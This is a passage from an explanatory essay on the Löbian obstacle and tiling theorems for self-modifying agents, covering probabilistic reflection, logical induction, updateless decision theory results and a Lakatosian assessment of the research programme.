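That small margin blocks Löb's proof. The proof would now use a sentence L equivalent to "if L has probability at least 98 per cent, then φ". Repeating the steps gives a weaker conditional, such as "if L has probability at least 98.1 per cent, then φ". This doesn't cover a probability between 98 and 98.1 per cent, so the proof can't derive L, which it needs to derive φ.

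The margin isn't just a convenient way to block the proof. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows that a system becomes inconsistent if, on top of very weak axioms, it assumes without any margin that whatever has probability 1 certainly has probability 1. The proof uses a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1":

1. The system is certain that if λ has probability 1, then λ is false.
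2. Suppose λ has probability 1. By the added assumption, the system is certain that it does.
3. So the system is certain that λ is false, which is incompatible with line 2. Hence λ doesn't have probability 1.
4. That is equivalent to λ, so the system has proved λ and gives it probability 1, which contradicts line 3.

Armstrong also found a counterexample to the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, which rules out finding another proof of it. The system can prove that 0 = 1 has a probability below 1 per cent, so it can also prove "if 0 = 1 has probability at least 99 per cent, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. The theorem would then imply that the system proves 0 = 1, which it doesn't, so the theorem fails. PA can't prove the corresponding statement, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

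Henkin's sentence also has a probabilistic counterpart, "this sentence is probably true". *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to settle such sentences with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem. The reflection principle doesn't determine their probability. A system can give the sentence probability 1 and be certain that it is probably true, or give it probability 0 and be certain that it is not probably true.

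Armstrong concluded that identical probabilistic systems could trust one another to within an arbitrarily small margin. He removed a reason for thinking this impossible but, as Demski and colleagues point out, did not give a positive tiling result.

### What the system can't believe about itself

To approve a successor of the same design, an agent would like to know that the design obeys the reflection principle. But the principle describes the system from outside, and the system can't assign it probability 1. Suppose it did, and let G again be equivalent to P('G') < 1.

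1. Reasoning inside the system, suppose P('G') < 1. By the principle, the system is certain of this, and therefore certain of G. So P('G') = 1, a contradiction.
2. The system concludes that P('G') = 1, which makes G false. So P(G) = 0.
3. Seen from outside, P(G) is below 1. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P('G') < 1, so it is certain of G, and P(G) = 1. This contradicts line 2.

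*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that a coherent system that obeys the principle must give probability 0 to the claim that its probabilities are coherent and obey the principle. The post came out of a plan to start with a small positive probability for that claim and build up trust by repeatedly conditioning on it. The result blocks this plan because a system can condition on a claim only if it gives the claim a positive probability.

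In the discussion, a commenter suggested allowing a fixed error ε in the version of the principle that the system believes. The original principle implies one form of this, in which the system is certain, for each particular sentence, that its probability estimate is very likely to be accurate to within ε. An agent would want a single statement covering all sentences, but someone recalled in reply that Christiano had proved this impossible when ε is small. So the probabilistic system resembles PA, which proves that each particular Goodstein sequence ends but can't prove that they all do.

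### The button again, at 99 per cent

Fallenstein's *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, which MIRI (2014) released with Fallenstein and Soares's paper, describes a second difficulty, which is that the agents in the procrastination paradox can wait forever even when they reason with Christiano's probabilities. This follows from the reflection principle alone.

Let Later(n) be the statement "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n waits if P gives Later(n) a probability of at least 99 per cent, and presses otherwise. T includes a description of this rule.

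1. Suppose P(Later(n)) is below 0.99 for some n.
2. Later(n + 1) implies Later(n), because an agent that comes after n + 1 also comes after n. So P(Later(n + 1)) is below 0.99 too.
3. By the reflection principle, the system is certain that P('Later(n + 1)') < 0.99. It is therefore certain that agent n + 1 presses.
4. If agent n + 1 presses, Later(n) is true. So P(Later(n)) = 1, which contradicts line 1.
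5. Therefore P(Later(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and no agent ever presses.

The system remains coherent but gives a probability of at least 99 per cent to a false statement. A stricter threshold, such as 99.9 per cent, doesn't help, because the same argument applies. If the probabilities stay strictly above the threshold, then for each later agent, reflection also makes the system certain that this agent won't press. In almost all the random models where somebody presses, the press happens at a time that isn't an ordinary whole number, as in the nonstandard models of the endless sequence of 2013.

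*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a version of the paradox for a related device, the reflective oracle. This oracle answers questions about how likely a randomised program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that such oracles exist, using a version of Kakutani's theorem. In the paradox, each agent must press a button if the oracle gives a later press a probability below 1, and may do anything otherwise. The oracle's only consistent answer is that a later press is certain at every step. No agent is then required to press, so the answer remains consistent even if nobody does.

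Fallenstein suggested considering only continuous utility functions, under which sufficiently late actions can make only a small difference. The button goal isn't continuous, because after any finite wait the outcome still depends entirely on what happens later. A commenter thought such infinite problems were too unlikely to take seriously. But the failure shows that replacing certainty with 99 per cent doesn't by itself prevent an agent from trusting its successors too much.

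### A market in mathematical statements

Christiano's system has all its probabilities from the start, whereas a real agent learns mathematics gradually. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities that a program can compute and improve from day to day.

The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70 per cent. Traders are programs that run in polynomial time, which means roughly that their running time doesn't grow impractically fast as the days go by. Meanwhile, a theorem prover gradually settles more sentences. The prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money. For example, if shares in a family of provable sentences stayed at 60 cents and some fast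 program could identify those sentences, a trader could keep buying the shares and make unlimited profits. The prices must therefore approach $1, possibly long before the theorem prover reaches the proofs.

Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm whose prices meet this criterion, though it is far too slow for practical use. The prices may be inconsistent on any given day and become coherent only in the limit, so the argument that no program can compute a coherent assignment does not rule out the algorithm.

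Logical inductors also develop accurate beliefs about their own prices. MIRI illustrates this with sentences that each state that their own price on day n is below 50 per cent. Their prices come extremely close to 50 per cent but move above and below it so irregularly that no polynomial-time method can predict which side the next one will be on.

### What the self-trust theorem establishes

Let Pₙ(φ) be the price of φ on day n, Eₙ the market's expectation on that day, and f(n) some later day. The self-trust theorem states, for a probability p:

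Eₙ[ 1(φ) × W ] ≳ p × Eₙ[ W ].

Here 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. The weight W is 0 if the later price of φ is p or less, rises steadily as the price increases above p, and reaches 1 at a small margin above p. The sign ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks to 0 as n grows. The theorem allows a different φ each day, as long as a fast program can list them.

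Dividing both sides by Eₙ[W] gives the usual reading, which is that the present system assigns φ a probability of at least about p, conditional on its later self assigning φ a probability above p.

A trader enforces this. Suppose the market repeatedly prices φ at only 70 cents, conditional on its later price being above 80 cents. The trader buys at 70 cents, with the purchase cancelled if the later price isn't above 80 cents, and otherwise sells at the later price. Each completed trade earns at least 10 cents, so a market that kept allowing these trades would violate the criterion.

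With a sharp cut-off instead of a gradual weight, the theorem would fail for sentences such as "my later price will be p or less", which are false whenever their later price is above p. The later price of such a sentence stays very close to p, where W is close to 0, so the gradual weight gives these cases little influence.

Philosophers have proposed a similar principle, also called Reflection, that people should treat their future selves as experts. *Distorted Reflection* discusses apparent counterexamples. For instance, someone who expects to forget what they had for dinner shouldn't adopt next year's uncertainty about it now. Logical inductors avoid this case because they keep all they have learned.

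The theorem gives an agent much of what the soundness schema was supposed to provide. It covers conclusions the agent hasn't reached yet, and the later self uses the same method as the present one. But the guarantee is only probabilistic and holds in the limit, and the theorem doesn't give a date by which the agent can rely on it.

The theorem is also only about beliefs. An agent could correctly expect its later self to know which numbers add to 8 and multiply to 12, and still have no reason to let that self write to the registers, because it might want a different sum. Even if they share a goal, choosing well requires knowing what each possible action would lead to. The market learns from sentences that get settled, but if the agent never writes 3 and 5, it may never be settled what would have happened if it had.

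### Eisenstat's tiling result

Sam Eisenstat found a case in which a logical inductor does come to trust its own actions. His agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of choices. The utility function is computable and continuous, which rules out goals like the button. On each turn, the agent compares the expected utility of choosing 0 with that of choosing 1, assuming it makes all later choices itself, and takes the better option.

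The result compares this agent with any program B that can quickly generate a sequence of choices without using information about the agent or its surroundings. For any fixed number of turns k, the gain the agent expects from letting B make its next k choices eventually shrinks to zero or becomes negative. Under a continuous utility function, any single choice matters less and less over time, so this gain would shrink to zero whatever the agent did. Eisenstat's theorem therefore rescales the utility on each turn.

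The main assumption is that the agent's expectation for "whatever I choose next" comes to match its expectation for the specific action it rates best. This must hold even in hypothetical histories where B made as many as k recent choices, and the two expectations must converge at a known rate. The proof then extends trust one turn at a time. On a single turn, the agent prefers its own choice to B's because it takes whichever action it rates higher. For two turns, the proof starts from what the agent will expect after the first turn, and uses a theorem related to the self-trust theorem to show that the agent's later preference also holds now. Repeating this step extends the result to k turns.

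### What breaks when the assumptions go

The published exposition of the result lists nine obstacles to a more general theorem. Several of them come from the requirement that B's choices be easy to compute in advance. The agent has to replace "B acts" with a specific list of 0s and 1s, which it couldn't do if B responded to the environment or to the agent's own prices. The theorem therefore shows that the agent won't hand control to something simple enough to simulate, but not that it would trust a cleverer successor, the case the Vingean principle is about.

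The number of turns has to stay fixed because each extra turn adds another approximation that must already be accurate. The exposition compares this to swimming to an island that keeps moving further away. A swimmer may be sure that anyone who kept swimming would reach it, yet stay on shore because they slightly doubt, at each stroke, that they would carry on. These doubts add up over many strokes, like the risks in Yudkowsky's thousand rewrites.

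The agent also needs to remember its past actions, because traders use that record to find the sentences that describe its actual situation among all the sentences of mathematics. If it forgets part of the record, its later self may judge actions as though the past had gone differently, so its present self can no longer safely rely on the later self's conclusions.

Some environments also violate the main assumption. Suppose a predictor works out which of two actions the agent will take, then assigns that action a payoff of 0 and the other a payoff of 1. The agent learns to expect 0 from "whatever I choose", but about a half from each action considered separately. It therefore has a reason to become a different kind of agent. In more ordinary environments, the agent may have no evidence about actions it never takes, which probably include rewriting its own code.

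The remaining obstacles concern how to define the value of an action. Eisenstat's agent puts different actions into a fixed formula for utility. This amounts to causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it would cause, and it goes wrong when something in the environment predicts the agent. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by the utility to expect on learning that the agent has taken it. Calculating this requires dividing by the probability that the agent takes the action. For a long sequence of actions, that probability may be tiny, which makes the estimate unstable.

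### A preliminary attempt at something more general

*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* sketches a theorem for agents that maximise expected utility in any fair environment. On each turn, the agent chooses an action together with the program that will make the next choice. It judges each pair evidentially, so against the predictor it expects 0 from either action and 0 from choosing at all. This removes the mismatch. The agent looks only one step ahead, so it doesn't have to condition on long sequences.

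The proof needs four assumptions:

- The expected utility of "I take an action" equals that of the action the agent actually takes.
- The environment is fair, in the sense that learning that this agent chose an action isn't bad news about the action.
- The agent can work out what a rival program would do next and can copy it.
- The agent trusts its later expectations even on the supposition that it takes a particular action.

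Copying matters because a rival program might otherwise have useful information that the agent can't reproduce. In the post's example, the environment rewards a dance whose steps the agent only partly remembers. If another program has the steps, the agent has a reason to turn into that program. But if the agent can compute that program's next move, it can make the move itself and remain an expected utility maximiser.

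Suppose the agent expected some rival to be a better successor than another maximiser. The maximiser would know the rival's next action and its choice of program for the turn after, and could copy both. It would therefore expect its own choice to do at least as well as the rival's. By the assumption about trust, the present agent must expect the same, which contradicts the supposition. If the agent breaks ties in favour of its own design, it builds maximisers forever.

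The assumption about later expectations is the weakest. The post calls it false in general, but plausible when the later self knows for certain which action it took. A commenter objected that logical inductors don't become certain of every true sentence. The author replied that this case needs certainty only about the agent's own action, which it can observe, but became less confident that the assumption holds for every supposition. The commenter proposed a weaker condition, but the author said it wouldn't be enough for the proof.

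The proof also relies on exact equalities, but logical inductors satisfy the corresponding relations only in the limit, so the swimmer's problem remains. The proof requires the agent to always take the action it rates best, which rules out exploring by occasionally acting at random. Without exploration, the agent gets no evidence about actions it never takes, and its conditional expectations can become meaningless. The author was also unsure how the agent would handle a version of the button problem in which it should wait as many turns as possible but still press eventually.

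## What do the tiling theorems of 2025 and 2026 prove?

The preliminary theorem for expected utility maximisers needed an assumption that its author called false in general. In March 2025 Demski and colleagues published tiling theorems based on updateless decision theory instead, which they describe as mathematical sketches. By their definition, one agent trusts another if it doesn't prefer to modify the other when it has the chance.

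This condition is weaker than the one A1 had to meet. A1 had to prove that anything A0 did would lead to the goal or to the default outcome. Here an agent trusts its later self if the expected utility of leaving it alone is at least as high as that of making any change from a particular set. An agent can therefore trust a mediocre later self because none of those changes would improve it. The trusted agent doesn't have to be a later version of the one that trusts it, so the definition also fits a person deciding whether to correct an AI system, or an AI system that leaves people free to shut it down.

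### Acting as one would have promised to act

Some decision theories give an agent a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose that Omega, a being that predicts agents perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10. On tails it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45.

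Once the coin has landed heads, paying is a pure loss, so an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory would refuse. If such an agent thinks ahead, it would therefore want to turn itself into one that pays.

Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates actions using the agent's prior, the probabilities it had before it observed anything. It recommends whatever response the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance, so a UDT agent pays the $10. Such an agent should have no use for commitments, and so no motive to rewrite itself, but this was only an intuition. The discussion of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a 2024 forum post, still treated it as unknown whether UDT would approve of itself, because there was no tiling theorem for it.

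A game with two buttons distinguishes the two versions of the theory. An experimenter asks an agent to press green or red, erases its memory of the answer, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. Two green presses earn $10, two red presses earn $5, and a mixed pair earns nothing. The agent knows these rules throughout. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each observation, so in this game it gives one action for the first request and one for the second.

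UDT 1.1 compares all four policies and chooses green both times. UDT 1.0, the original version, chooses one action at a time and has to guess the other. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that its other answer is red, green is worth 0.2 × $10 = $2 and red is worth 0.8 × $5 = $4, so it presses red both times and earns $5. If the experimenter did not announce the second asking, the agent would face the same observation twice, and UDT 1.0 would press green.

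### When the agent settles everything at once

To let the agent modify itself, we add one more action, M, to its options the first time it is asked. If it takes M, it presses green and rewires itself to press green the second time too.

Demski and colleagues pair every self-modifying action with an ordinary action that looks the same from outside. In their example, the lookalike for a robot soldering its own circuits is the robot pretending to solder them. The lookalike of M is an ordinary press of green. To get a policy's effective policy, they replace each self-modifying action with its lookalike and change the policy's decisions as the self-modification would have. Any policy that starts with M has the effective policy "green, then green", even if its original second answer was red.

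The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness, which states that policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. Under this assumption, rewards and penalties depend only on what an agent does, not on how it came to do it. A fair environment could penalize agents for walking east, since they can walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++. Every tiling theorem needs a similar assumption, because an environment could otherwise penalize agents for keeping their design.

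A self-modifying policy is worth the same as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the button game, M and an ordinary pair of green presses both earn $10.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in one calculation, so it never has to trust one of its decisions when making another. The calculation also goes against the Vingean principle because it settles the agent's response to every possible observation beforehand.

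### When it decides one step at a time

UDT 1.0 is a better test because it leaves its other decisions open, but it can have a good reason to modify itself. For example, the agent that valued green at $2 and red at $4 values the self-modification M at $10, because M would make its two answers match.

One theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out such cases by assuming Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each action in that policy, judged separately, must look at least as good as the agent's own action at that point. Suppose the agent took a self-modifying action because it looked strictly better than every ordinary one. By Policy Fairness, the effective policy would be just as good overall as the agent's own. By Policy Coordination, the ordinary action in the effective policy would then look at least as good as the self-modifying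 one, which contradicts the supposition.

The button agent violates the assumption, since two green presses earn $10 but a single green press looks worth only $2. Demski and colleagues object that their own theorem does not explain how an agent can trust itself. The agent's trust comes from a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it thinks well of its own decisions, and hardly depends on how it makes them.

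### A chain from the rewrite back to the original

Their main theorem makes the agent reason about its own rule. It keeps UDT 1.0 and uses five assumptions:

- Limited Self-Modification: a self-modifying action changes exactly one decision, at some other observation, and can't force a further self-modification.
- Fine-Grained Fairness: a self-modifying action is worth as much as its lookalike would be if the agent were going to make the forced decision anyway.
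- Faith in Joint Argmax: suppose the agent learns only that its other action is "the one from the best pair of actions", and not which action that is. With the right first action, it still expects at least as much as the best pair is worth.
- Action Coordination: the agent is certain that the other action that looks best on its own is also the one from the best pair.
- Knowledge of Decision Procedure: the agent is certain that it takes whichever action its rule ranks highest.

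"Argmax" is the mathematician's word for the option with the highest value. For the button game, write V(a) for the utility the agent expects if its first answer is a, and V(a, b) for what it expects if its second answer is also b. The proof compares M with the ordinary answers:

1. V(M) = V(green, green), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most the highest value of V(a, green) for any ordinary answer a, since green is one of those answers.
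3. That is at most the highest value of V(a, b) for any pair with an ordinary first answer.
4. That is at most the highest value of V(a, "the second answer in the best pair"), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
5. That equals the highest value of V(a, "the answer that looks best at the second asking"), by Action Coordination.
6. That equals the highest value of V(a), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent is already certain that it will give the answer that looks best, so supposing it changes nothing.

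So M is worth no more than the best ordinary answer. The quotation marks in lines 4 and 5 matter because the agent supposes that its second answer fits a description without supposing that it is green or that it is red.

Whether the assumptions hold depends on how sure the agent is of its second answer:

| Chance the agent gives to green at the second asking | Value of green now | Value of red now | Value of M |
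|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | $2 | $4 | $10 |
| 90 per cent | $9 | $0.50 | $10 |
| 100 per cent | $10 | $0 | $10 |

At 20 per cent, Action Coordination fails. Red looks best when the agent is asked the second time, but the best pair contains green, and the value drops from $10 in line 4 to $4 in line 5. The agent would rightly prefer to modify itself.

At 90 per cent the agent already presses green, but its remaining doubt costs it $1, so it still prefers M. If it is sure that its single and joint rankings agree, and is unsure only which colour they will produce, Action Coordination holds. Line 4 then fails instead, because the agent expects only $9 from "the second answer in the best pair". Only the agent in the last row has no reason to change itself. Even there the theorem gives only a tie, so the agent would need a tie-breaking rule to be sure of keeping its design.

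An appendix to the paper proves a variant with a simpler form of coordination, in which learning one of the agent's actions never changes what it should do elsewhere. This condition would exclude the button game, because if the agent answers red one time it is asked, red becomes its best answer the other time.

### Knowing the value before the move

Demski and colleagues regard the main theorem as Vingean because the agent needn't know which actions it will take, only that they come from its rule. But they point out that Faith in Joint Argmax nearly breaks the Vingean principle, because the agent must know or overestimate how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare this to a chess player who knows the value of the next move without knowing the move.

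Together, the assumptions are stricter than that comparison suggests. Lines 5 and 6 reduce the quantity in line 4 to V(a), which is an average of V(a, green) and V(a, red), weighted by how likely the agent thinks each second answer is. An average can equal the highest value only if every answer with a positive probability has that value. So the agent can be unsure of its later choice only between options it values equally. Deep Blue's programmers, by contrast, could easily have thought some of the moves it might play were worse than others.

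Line 4 plays much the same role as the step from □Safe(b) to Safe(b), which A1 could not take because of Löb's theorem. The UDT agent must infer "it is as good as the best" from "my rule will pick it". No counterpart of Löb's theorem makes this step contradictory, and the agent in the table's last row can take it. But the tiling theorem assumes that the agent has this confidence, without explaining how the agent could acquire it.

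Another weakness is that the proof puts expectations inside expectations, because the agent estimates the results of a rule that depends on the agent's own estimates. This requires probabilities that can refer to themselves. Demski and colleagues suggest redoing the theorem with Christiano's reflection principle, but acknowledge that no program can compute the probabilities involved.

Demski and colleagues call the restrictions on self-modification "obviously severe". Every modification must be certain to work and must change only one decision. A rewrite that made the agent's search faster or gave it more memory would change many decisions at once, so the theorem doesn't cover A1's choice to build A0 with a larger memory. They expect to be able to loosen this restriction a good deal, but not to remove it for agents that learn. If a modification changes an agent permanently, the agent never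 sees its full consequences in finite time, so it can't learn from experience whether the change was good.

### A prior that hasn't had time to think

The theorems apply to an agent whose prior is fixed and sensible. Demski and colleagues would like to extend them to logical induction, but a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, and UDT relies on those early beliefs. An agent that keeps the commitments its earliest self would have made may therefore be acting on unreasonable beliefs.

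They want the agent to act as though it had learned from later information unless it has a good reason not to. A variant of Omega's game shows what they have in mind. The coin is now biased by an unknown amount, and Omega lets the agent watch some practice tosses. If Omega's prediction concerns what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate h, the chance of heads, and pay when

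(1 − h) × $100 > h × $10,

that is, when h is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay, as in the original game. In this example, UDT takes account of evidence exactly when Omega does.

It isn't yet clear how to get a logical inductor to behave like this. Much of what it learns comes from its own reasoning, and there is no obvious list of "observations" for a policy to respond to. The agent's entire state of belief could serve as the observation, but a sentence describing all its current probabilities is much longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat proposed extra rules for the probabilities of such long sentences in unpublished work. Demski and colleagues conjecture that these rules and a few others would be enough for a more realistic tiling theorem, but they haven't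 proved one.

### Two attempts to go further

Demski's second paper, *Communication & Trust*, followed later in 2025. His *Understanding Trust Project Update*, from January 2026, calls it an incremental improvement. The earlier theorems treated self-modifying actions as a separate class with known effects. In the second paper, any action may have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This is closer to the situation of a physical machine, such as a robot that climbs a ladder to change a light bulb and may fall and damage its own circuits, even though climbing isn't normally considered self-modification. Scott Garrabrant's idea of letting different instances of a UDT agent communicate prompted the paper. According to the writing notes that abramdemski (2025) posted, the first informal sketch of the proof was wrong, and several drafts of a formal version were discarded.

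*Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026), an unreviewed note that names no author, adapts the first paper's main theorem to try to let the agent learn the confidence it needs. It first lets the agent fall short of the Faith in Joint Argmax assumption by some amount ε. The proof uses that assumption only once, so the error does not grow in later lines, and the agent prefers a self-modification by at most ε. In the middle row of the button table, ε is the $1 difference between M and an ordinary press of green. Errors in the last two lines of the proof add further amounts, which the note bounds by the probability the agent gives to those lines' assumptions being false.

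Next, the agent faces the same pair of decisions repeatedly. It tests rules that each recommend a pair of actions and predict a reward, and it learns which predictions to believe. Under the note's conditions, the strength of its preference for modifying itself, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero.

An agent's average error can shrink to zero even if it keeps making mistakes forever. Suppose the agent overvalues a rewrite by $1 on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and makes no mistake on the others. After 10,000 rounds it has made 100 mistakes, an average error of one cent a round. A guarantee that the average error shrinks to zero is therefore reasonable if each mistake costs a dollar, but poor if a single mistaken rewrite can't be undone.

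The first version of the result also requires payoffs under which one first action is best whatever the second action is. This alone excludes the button game, where the best answer depends on the other answer. The agent's action at one observation must also carry no information about its action at the other. The note offers two ways to drop this second requirement. In one, the agent checks that the action it takes is best whatever it does elsewhere, but it may then settle into a suboptimal pattern of behaviour.

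The agent can instead commit to exploring, trying every pair of ordinary actions infinitely often but ever more rarely. This removes all the conditions on the payoffs. An agent in the button game would eventually learn that two green presses earn $10 and would seldom do anything else. It never has to try a rewrite, because under Fine-Grained Fairness the matching pair of ordinary actions has the same value. But exploring requires that the situation repeat with stable average rewards and that the agent be able to survive the harm its actions cause. In the register world, an exploring agent would have to keep writing 3 and 5 occasionally, losing 1,000 units each time.

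The note replaces knowledge the agent was supposed to have from the start with experience, and in that sense its claim to remove omniscience is fair. It doesn't extend the theorem to new agents. A rewrite still changes one decision of an agent that keeps the same system of beliefs, and the note leaves open what happens when the successor has a different system. The proofs also need checking, because an appendix example meant to show that one group of conditions is weaker than another violates a condition in the group it is supposed to satisfy. The main results don't depend on that example.

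Demski has also made trust between two separate systems of belief a direction for his own research. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, an outline for a mentoring programme, one logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy and another the progress of AI. The problem is to work out when one should trust the other.

### Demski's reasons for leaving the Löbian approach

Around the time Demski was drafting the first paper, another researcher asked him how important the Löbian obstacle was. The researcher thought it mattered for an AI that improves itself without limit all the way to superintelligence, but made the work much harder. A learning algorithm with a fixed top level, which the AI never rewrites, might still produce a very powerful system and be easier to reason about.

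Demski answered that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thought probabilistic tiling results were strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and that expected value was a better way to think about agents in any case. He preferred not to try to prove a safety condition for every action. His plan was to prove that the system as a whole has certain safety properties and that these properties tile under reasonable assumptions, then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly false. He still expected reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, though he hoped to use a related result by James Payor there instead.

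He was also less hopeful than the researcher about a fixed top level. If nobody knows what algorithm a system has learned, nobody can rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement.

Demski's objection about suspicious-looking solutions is understandable given κ and the nested inaccessible sets, which are stranger than anything in *Understanding Trust*. But the theorems he has published don't yet establish that probabilistic results are strong enough. They cover changes to one decision at a time, and they assume the agent is so confident in later choices that it has almost nothing to be unsure about. The proof-based agents with κ could at least approve a successor with more memory that would find answers they hadn't found. Work on proofs has also continued without Demski. Payor published *Working through a small tiling result* two months after Demski's first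 paper.

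## Is the series of repairs progressive or degenerating by Lakatos's criteria?

Demski's loss of interest in the Löbian approach doesn't show that the approach failed. Researchers also leave a line of work when something else looks easier or more urgent. Imre Lakatos wanted to judge research independently of how researchers feel about it. He compared each theory in a series with the one before, to see whether the change had led to anything new or had only removed a known difficulty. Most of his examples came from physics and chemistry, and the repairs to the Löbian obstacle make no physical predictions, so his criteria need some adapting.

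### Hard core, belt and plan

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) described a research programme as a series of theories that share a hard core of claims its supporters have decided not to give up. The supporters also make further assumptions, called the protective belt, which they change when problems arise. The core of Newton's programme is his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. The belt includes assumptions about the masses and positions of the planets and about how telescopes work.

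Lakatos imagined a planet that strays slightly from its predicted path. A Newtonian keeps the law of gravitation and proposes that an unknown small planet is pulling on the first one, then calculates its orbit and builds a bigger telescope to look for it. If the telescope shows nothing, the Newtonian suggests that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet, and sends a satellite to find the cloud. Each suggestion protects the core of the theory and adds a claim that someone can check. Finding the cloud would count as a success for Newtonian theory.

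A good programme also has a plan for developing its belt, which Lakatos called the positive heuristic. Newton began with a single planet, treated as a point, moving around a fixed sun. His own third law ruled this out, because the planet must also pull the sun, so he let both move around their common centre of gravity. Later he added more planets, gave them size and allowed for the pull between them. He knew from the start that his first model was false and roughly how he would replace it. He made most of these changes to solve problems in the theory, not in response to new observations.

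Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, called a series of theories theoretically progressive if each new theory predicts some fact that people previously had no reason to expect. The series is also empirically progressive if some of these predictions turn out to be true. A series is progressive if it is both, and degenerating otherwise. In 1968 he had allowed successful predictions to come only now and then, as long as every step added content.

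Lakatos used the term "ad hoc" for three kinds of unsatisfactory change:

- An empty change predicts nothing new. His example is Galileo's theory that objects on earth naturally move in circles, which ruled out nothing that the theories Galileo wanted to improve had not already ruled out.
- A failed change makes new predictions, but none of them comes true. Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposed a theory of this kind in 1924, and experiments refuted all its new predictions.
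- A patch may make new predictions, some of them correct, but it doesn't follow from any plan. Lakatos's example is the formula for radiation that Max Planck published in 1900, which Planck had fitted to the data before he could explain it.

### What makes a fact new

At first Lakatos counted a fact as new only if nobody had known it beforehand. This rule excluded the slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which Newton's theory can't fully explain. Astronomers had known about it for decades when Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for it, yet most physicists regarded that success as strong support for Einstein.

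Lakatos accepted his co-author Elie Zahar's correction that a known fact can count as new for a programme if nobody devised the programme's hard core to explain it and no rival predicts it (*Imre Lakatos*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016). Mercury's orbit, for example, counted in favour of Einstein's theory because he had designed the theory to solve other problems. John Worrall, an editor of Lakatos's papers, reformulated the idea to say that a fact supports a theory if nobody used that fact to build the theory.

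Zahar's and Worrall's version of Lakatos's novelty criterion suits mathematics better than the original, because a theorem doesn't become true on a particular date. Under their version, a theorem counts as novel if nobody chose the axioms in order to prove it.

### Progress without observations

Lakatos began as a philosopher of mathematics, and he applied the words "progressive" and "degenerating" there too. His *Proofs and Refutations* follows the history of a conjecture by Euler about solids with flat faces. If such a solid has V corners, E edges and F faces, the conjecture states that

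V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of each, and 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

One response is to declare that the hollow cube isn't a proper polyhedron. Lakatos called this monster-barring. It saves the conjecture by changing what "polyhedron" means, without explaining why the formula failed.

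It is more useful to look for the step in the proof that the counterexample breaks. Augustin-Louis Cauchy had tried to prove the conjecture by removing one face and stretching the rest flat. This works for a cube but not for a picture frame, because of the hole in its middle. A frame with mitred corners has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 0. The step that fails is the assumption that the solid can be flattened. Making this assumption a condition of the theorem gives a smaller claim than Euler's, but also explains where the formula holds and why.

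A condition can also exclude too much. A cube with a square hole drilled straight through it, which leaves two of its faces ring-shaped, has 16 corners, 24 edges and 10 faces. Since 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, a ban on all solids with holes would exclude a case in which the formula is correct. The next task is to find a general relationship that covers solids with and without holes.

Lakatos's example of a degenerating programme outside empirical science was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Carnap wanted to measure how strongly evidence supports a scientific theory. This raised smaller problems, whose solutions raised still smaller ones, and the work ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos accepted a change of problem if the new one was more important, but he objected when people ended up solving only problems that their own earlier solutions had created.

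For the repairs, a reasonable substitute for a new fact is a theorem or use that nobody designed the repair to give. Someone must have proved the theorem or worked out the use, and the result must depend at least partly on the repair. It should also matter for some independent reason, because any set of axioms has endless trivial consequences. This standard is easier to meet than Lakatos's in one respect, because mathematicians usually announce a theorem only after proving it, while a physicist who makes a bold prediction risks being wrong.

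### The repairs one by one

| Repair | Difficulty it answered | What it gave up | Unplanned result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless sequence of guarded theories | Agents on the ladder run out of successors | Soundness | The procrastination paradox, which counts against it |
| Endless sequence of sound theories | The guarded theories prove falsehoods | Trust in proofs of goals that aren't Π₁ | A use for agents that add up discounted rewards |
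| Parametric polymorphism | Each successor reasons in a weaker theory | Goals that don't mention κ | Kosoy's use in a measure of intelligence, where the paradox returned |
| Model polymorphism | κ has no clear meaning | Modest assumptions about sets | None |
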